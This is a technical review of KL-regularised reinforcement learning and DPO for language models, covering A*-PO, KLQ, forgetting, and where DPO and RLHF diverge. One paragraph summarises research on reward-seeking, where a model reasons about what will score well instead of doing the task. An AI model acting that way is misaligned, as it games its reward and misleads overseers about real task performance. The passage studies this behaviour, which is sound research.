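In practice, Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 to estimate V* and β = 0.001 in the second stage. With 8 samples, estimating V* at β = 0.001 would give 0 if all the answers were wrong and above 0.99 if even one were right, while β = 0.5 gives 0.29 for one correct answer and 0.48 for two. Because the two stages use different values of β, no policy can make the loss zero. But V* is the same for every response to a prompt, so with fresh samples it drops out of the average gradient, leaving a term proportional to the gradient of J at β = 0.001. The first stage therefore reduces noise without changing the target, as long as the policy takes only small steps between samples.

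They trained Qwen2.5 models on the MATH dataset and tested them on MATH500. Before training, the two models below scored 45.8% and 62.8%.

| Model size | Method | Accuracy | KL from reference | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | PPO | 57.0% | 0.151 | 10.8 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 58.0% | 0.091 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 billion | A*-PO | 57.8% | 0.069 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 74.4% | 0.133 | 20.5 |
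| 7 billion | GRPO | 73.2% | 0.172 | 20.2 |
| 7 billion | A*-PO | 76.2% | 0.078 | 11.0 |

A policy is not optimal at any β if another policy has both a higher reward and a lower divergence. On these figures, this is true of PPO and GRPO for the larger model. The differences in accuracy are close to what chance could produce on 500 problems, so the stronger evidence is that A*-PO reached similar accuracy with about half the divergence. A*-PO was still far from the optimal policy for its β of 0.001, which would almost always be right on any training problem that the reference policy can solve at all.

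Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO finds a near-optimal policy with a manageable number of samples and no special exploration. The proof assumes that the reference policy's chance of solving each problem is above some positive level. Their algorithm can optionally discard prompts for which all 8 answers sampled from the reference policy are wrong.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces the other algorithm, KLQ, which works token by token. It writes the value of a token as

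Q(s, a) = β log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + V(s),

and trains this quantity to match estimates of the reward, minus penalties, that follows the token. Improving the estimate of Q automatically changes the policy. With a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, KLQ optimized J about as well as PPO did.

KLQ and PPO may both have stopped short of the maximum. The paper proves that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that penalizes divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping, so the two methods may well stop at the same place. An LLM judge also consistently preferred KLQ's responses, a difference that J does not capture. Two policies with the same J are equally far from π* but can be far from each other.

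### Explanations based on the training path

If training stops before the optimum, or has no unique optimum, the resulting policy depends on the path training takes. In the example with two correct answers, the following three policies are always correct, so they are all optimal at β = 0. The reference policy conditioned on being correct has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the original reference policy. The divergence is 1.66 nats for always giving the common answer and 4.61 nats for always giving the rare one. The exact gradient leads towards always giving the common answer, and the natural gradient leads to the conditioned reference policy, so both stay near the minimum divergence for an always-correct policy without any penalty.

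Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report the same tendency in language models and call it "RL's Razor". On-policy training, which learns from the model's own samples, stays close to the starting model even when nothing in the objective requires it. In the example, this happens because each update strengthens answers in proportion to how often the policy already gives them. Supervised training on someone else's solutions has no such tendency and could just as easily teach the rare answer. Sampling noise can still lead an on-policy run elsewhere. In some runs by GX-Chen and colleagues, where the model was asked for a 1 or a 2, it settled on the less likely number.

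*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) offers a theory of why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities. It treats the model as a mixture of two behaviors, old and new. Supervised training on new data alone drives the weight of the old behavior to zero, even if the model already represents both behaviors perfectly, because any probability left on the old behavior could instead be used to fit the new data. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence to a target that contains both behaviors keeps both.

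However, that target already includes the old behavior at the desired weight. The theory explains retention by what the optimum contains, so it doesn't explain why training without a penalty forgets less. It does predict that adding old examples has different effects under the two objectives. In supervised training, adding a share of old examples changes the optimum so that it keeps that share of old behavior. With the reverse KL objective, old examples leave the optimum unchanged and only prevent small batches from missing the old behavior entirely.

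Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies which habits spread during training when several earn the same reward. One toy model has rich-get-richer dynamics, in which small initial advantages grow. The growing ratio between the two correct answers is an example. The exact optimum also depends on the starting model, but it keeps the ratio between equally rewarded answers fixed.

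The post *Physics of RL* considers reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will score well instead of just doing the task. In its toy model, training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it can emerge even if its starting probability is very low.

To see roughly how this can happen, suppose a run makes 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 useful updates, while a habit that helps with all of them, using the same weights each time, gets 10,000. With only one kind of task, both habits would get the same number. This effect is absent from the exact optimum, where the solution for each prompt does not depend on the other tasks in the training set.

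## When DPO has the same optimum and when it does not

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as a way to find the policy that maximizes J without computing J. The derivation is correct, but real preference data and networks rarely meet all its conditions.

### From the tilted distribution to the loss

Inverting the formula for the tilted distribution, as before, shows that a policy π with the same support as π_ref is optimal for the reward

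r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z is hard to compute, but it cancels from the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)].

The Bradley–Terry model depends on the rewards only through this difference. Substituting the right-hand side into the model's negative log-likelihood for the recorded choices gives the DPO loss.

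In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 has implicit rewards of −0.684, 0.316 and 1.316. These are the true rewards minus β log Z, so the gaps between them equal the gaps between the true rewards.

A reward and its optimal policy therefore give every recorded choice the same probability, so a reward fits the choices best exactly when its optimal policy has the lowest DPO loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this even for choices that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward exists.

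DPO gives the same policy as RLHF on the same comparisons if a best-fitting reward exists, the comparisons determine it for every response, neither network restricts the fit, and reinforcement learning fully maximizes J. That policy is optimal for what people want only if their choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

### Does the reference policy have to agree with the labelers?

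*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the derivation needs another condition for DPO and RLHF to optimize the same thing: the RLHF optimum must give each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The condition fails if the reference policy favors the rejected response strongly enough.

Suppose that the reference policy writes the worse response 100 times as often as the better one, the reward gap is 1 and β = 1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e, so it still writes the worse one about 37 times as often. DPO has the same optimum, because labelers choose the better response 73% of the time and the DPO loss is therefore lowest when the log-odds of that response have risen by exactly 1. The substitution in the derivation uses only the change in the odds, so it is valid whichever response the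 optimal policy favors.

The example does show that a policy can lower or even minimize the DPO loss and still give a higher probability to the response that people reject. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF has this property too, as a result of its chosen trade-off between reward and divergence. Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint that favors the preferred response in absolute terms. That may be a better target for some purposes, but it differs from J.

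They also warn that DPO's gradient fades before the policy comes to favor the preferred response. The gradient contains the factor σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the change so far in the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. This factor starts at 0.5 whatever the reference policy prefers. In the example, Δ must reach 4.6 nats before the policy gives the two responses even odds, and by then the factor is 0.39 at β = 0.1 and 0.01 at β = 1. The slowdown is therefore minor unless β is large.

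### Choices that no reward can explain

Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each rate implies a reward gap of ln 3, so people should prefer A to C 90% of the time. If they actually do so 75% of the time, no reward function fits all three rates, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C.

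In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure such failures by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The sum must be zero under the Bradley–Terry model, and here it is 1.10. The average square of this sum over random triples, which they call triangle-curl, is zero exactly when a reward can explain the choices. They prove that larger networks can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error that triangle-curl measures.

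The failure is worse when preferences form a true cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so DPO and RLHF with a fitted reward both return the reference policy. Failures of the Bradley–Terry model therefore harm the two methods equally if neither network is restricted.

### One-sided data and the missing minimizer

If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the DPO loss for that pair is −log σ(βΔ). This loss falls toward zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so no policy minimizes the loss. A larger β doesn't help, because it only changes how large Δ must be for a given loss.

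One-sided data are common. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of winning all three of three comparisons. With a single comparison per prompt, the data are always one-sided, and disagreement on one prompt can limit the gap on another only through the network's shared weights.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that β no longer keeps the policy near the reference. They tested this with three responses, comparing each pair once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave nearly all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. In another test, a response that never won ended with a probability near zero.

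In theory RLHF has the same defect, since the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. In practice a reward model produces finite numbers, and developers regularize it or stop training early. Suppose the learned gap is 3 between two responses that the reference policy writes equally often. The RLHF optimum then gives the better response a probability of 95% at β = 1 and 57% at β = 10. DPO moves toward 100% in both cases because it skips the reward model, whose imperfect fit keeps the gap finite in RLHF.

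Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different objective, identity preference optimization (IPO). Its reward is the probability that a response beats a random rival. Because this lies between 0 and 1, an optimum exists at every β. For each recorded comparison, IPO minimizes

[Δ − 1/(2β)]².

Each comparison now has a finite target, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.05 nats at β = 10. With two equally likely responses, one of which always wins, the IPO optimum gives the winner a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

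They also report a four-response test at β = 0.1 in which DPO and IPO chose different winners. IPO favored a response that beats each rival 75% of the time, while DPO favored one that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. If the pairs were sampled evenly, the DPO loss can't explain this, because a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by total wins, which also puts IPO's choice first. The difference probably came from the sampling or the training.

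### What β does during a DPO run

Real DPO runs stop after a limited number of steps, and β affects how far they get. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β σ(−βΔ). The β in front scales every update, while the β inside the sigmoid determines how large Δ must become before the update fades.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates these effects. Suppose that training effectively stops once the slope falls below some small number τ. The final gap is then

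Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start and the policy doesn't move. As β rises further, the gap grows to a peak at about β = 4.6τ and then shrinks. The usual rule, that a smaller β allows a larger departure from the reference, holds only when β is above that value.

Kruzhilov trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the HelpSteer3 preference data, using plain gradient descent and five random seeds. The final divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller β the policy hardly moved. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW hide much of this effect and shift it to much smaller β, so developers who use them with β around 0.1 are unlikely to see it.

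These results may reconcile two opposite descriptions of β. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that smaller values anchor the policy more tightly to the reference, whereas in J larger values do. Its description fits runs to the left of the peak, where small updates limit the policy. The paper also gives each comparison its own β, between 0.03 and 0.3, based on other language models' assessments of how serious and certain the difference is. This beat a well-tuned single β on two of four models, after correcting for response length.

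The loss is also a poor guide to how far a policy has moved, because it depends only on the product βΔ. A loss of 0.5 on one comparison corresponds to a gap Δ of 4.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 43 nats at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov rescales the loss so that β no longer multiplies the updates. This does not change the optimum, and it lets developers set β and the learning rate separately.

### Responses that no comparison covers

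Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often, and the only data is one comparison, which the first response won against the second. At β = 0.1, consider two policies:

| Policy | Winner | Loser | Unseen response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Degenerate | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.989999 | 0.34 |

The degenerate policy has the lower loss because it makes the winner 10,000 times as likely as the loser, while the sensible policy makes it 6 times as likely. The loss has no term for the unseen response. The degenerate policy is also the exact RLHF optimum for its implicit reward, which is −0.35 for the winner, −1.27 for the loser and 0.11 for the unseen response, and the data don't rule this reward out.

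Neither IPO nor ranking more than two responses at a time solves this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with three responses in which infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss, and their proof of uniqueness requires comparisons that cover every response the reference policy can generate. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO's likelihood to groups of responses and shows that the score of any response without a comparison still cancels.

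RLHF has the same gap in its data, but the reward model fills it explicitly by giving the unseen response a score. The KL penalty then discourages the policy from writing that response 99% of the time unless the score is high. The score may be wrong, but J still depends on how often the policy writes the response.

No dataset covers all the responses of a language model, so developers depend on generalization and on a good choice of pairs. Han and colleagues study how to choose which pairs to label after generating many responses per prompt. They assume that the model can represent the optimum, and prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far DPO falls short of the best J. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through one matrix, which describes how precisely the comparisons determine the parameters that matter for J. In their experiments, choosing pairs based on this matrix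 required fewer labels than choosing them by common rules of thumb.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

Researchers have repeatedly seen the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response fall during DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where the prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and each response was one token. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

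| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" also made "Yes" much more likely.

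The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as preferred. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so another model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

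The optimal policy gives less probability than the reference to any response whose reward is below β log Z, even if that response was preferred to a worse one. A fall in the probability of a preferred response therefore isn't by itself evidence that DPO missed the optimum. But if the reward ranks refusals above compliance, the optimal policy refuses at least as often as the reference.

The loss permits this outcome because it constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, but that doesn't explain why training produces it. If each response had its own independent score, gradient descent on one comparison would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave all others unchanged, so the winner's probability would always rise. A fall in the winner's probability must therefore come from parameters that responses share.

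A language model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on one comparison pushes the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues prove that this raises the scores of other tokens in proportion to how well their vectors align with that difference.

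For example, suppose the vectors are fixed at (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the text vector in the direction (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the text vector raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3.

| Units moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
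| 1 | 69% | 1.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.05% | 76% |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 8.5 to 464, so the loss falls as intended. This small model could represent any distribution over the three tokens, so the failure doesn't come from a lack of capacity. It happens because the difference between two similar tokens points away from what they have in common.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors and trained on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. The more similar the two responses were, the more probability the preferred response lost, and with the least similar pairs it gained probability. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, didn't predict the effect. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall in refusals and raised refusal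 rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response.

Changing the shape of the loss is less promising. According to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026), many preference losses push the model in the same directions and differ only in how they weight those directions. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. IPO's finite target for Δ limits how far the gap between the two responses grows, but it doesn't control where their lost probability goes.

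### A network that cannot represent the optimum

When the policy network can't represent the optimum, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Among the policies the network can represent, RLHF searches for the one with the highest J, while DPO searches for the one whose implicit reward best predicts the recorded choices. DPO's result therefore depends on which pairs people compared.

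Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three equally likely responses A, B and C, now with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise A only by lowering B. Their proof concerns large β, but the same thing happens at β = 1:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
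|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers for each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the same one-parameter policy | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |
| Tilted distribution | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |

If most comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the probability of A to fit the 73% of labelers who prefer it to C. The network then has to lower the probability of B, the best response, and the average reward drops below that of the reference policy. RLHF can't score lower on J than the reference policy, because the reference is one of the policies it optimizes over.

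Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fitted reward can vary in ways the policy can't express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

A restricted reward model reverses the advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization, and evaluates each policy by J with the true reward.

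| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | either can win |

If the reward and policy networks are restricted in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can perform better than both. Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO, with new comparisons between responses from the current policy.

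Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large on safety data, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a restricted policy. Online DPO did better when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was also restricted.

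### DPO against online training

Shi and colleagues also review results from larger experiments. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF beat DPO on safety and programming tasks when it had a perfect reward signal. Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF could beat DPO if the reward model was good. In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, DPO did better than PPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a weak reward model.

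Some of these experiments give the two methods different information. A perfect reward signal, such as a set of program tests, contains much that a fixed set of preference comparisons doesn't, so a win for RLHF is little evidence about the DPO loss function. It is harder to explain why RLHF would win when its reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. Fitting a reward can lose information about the choices but can't add any, so the advantage must come from how the reward model generalizes or from what happens during reinforcement learning.

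Fresh samples are one plausible source of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's current responses, so if the reward model scores them sensibly, the scores would reveal that the policy had moved nearly all its probability to an unseen response, or from refusals to compliance. If so, online DPO, which also trains on fresh samples, should close most of the gap. But Shi and colleagues prove that it need not do so when the policy is restricted, and they cite experiments by Swamy and colleagues in which online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

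Another explanation is that a reward is easier to learn than a policy. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy trained with DPO has to encode the soft value of every partial response, which depends on both the reward and the reference model. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features. Given n comparisons, the error in the reward can shrink like k log(d)/n if the reward model exploits this sparsity, while DPO's error shrinks only like d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

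The theorem is weaker than it looks, because the faster rate belongs to an estimator that is hard to compute. For a practical estimator, the paper proves an error of order √(k log(d)/n). This is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. The paper's experiments are more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and the same starting model, a reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage was larger with less data.

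The form of the loss may matter less. Yamashita and colleagues compared their extension of DPO with GRPO on a toy programming task with 60 checks, where both methods learned from fresh samples. When the only feedback was whether a program passed every check, neither reached a 90% success rate within 512,000 sampled programs. On easier versions of the task, they learned at nearly the same pace. When the DPO-style method could also use comparisons between partly correct programs, it reached 90% after about 100,000 samples in every run. GRPO, with the share of passed checks as its reward, reached 90% in 7 of 15 runs. The large differences came from which comparisons the methods could use, not from replacing a policy gradient with DPO's likelihood, though the policy was far simpler than a language model.
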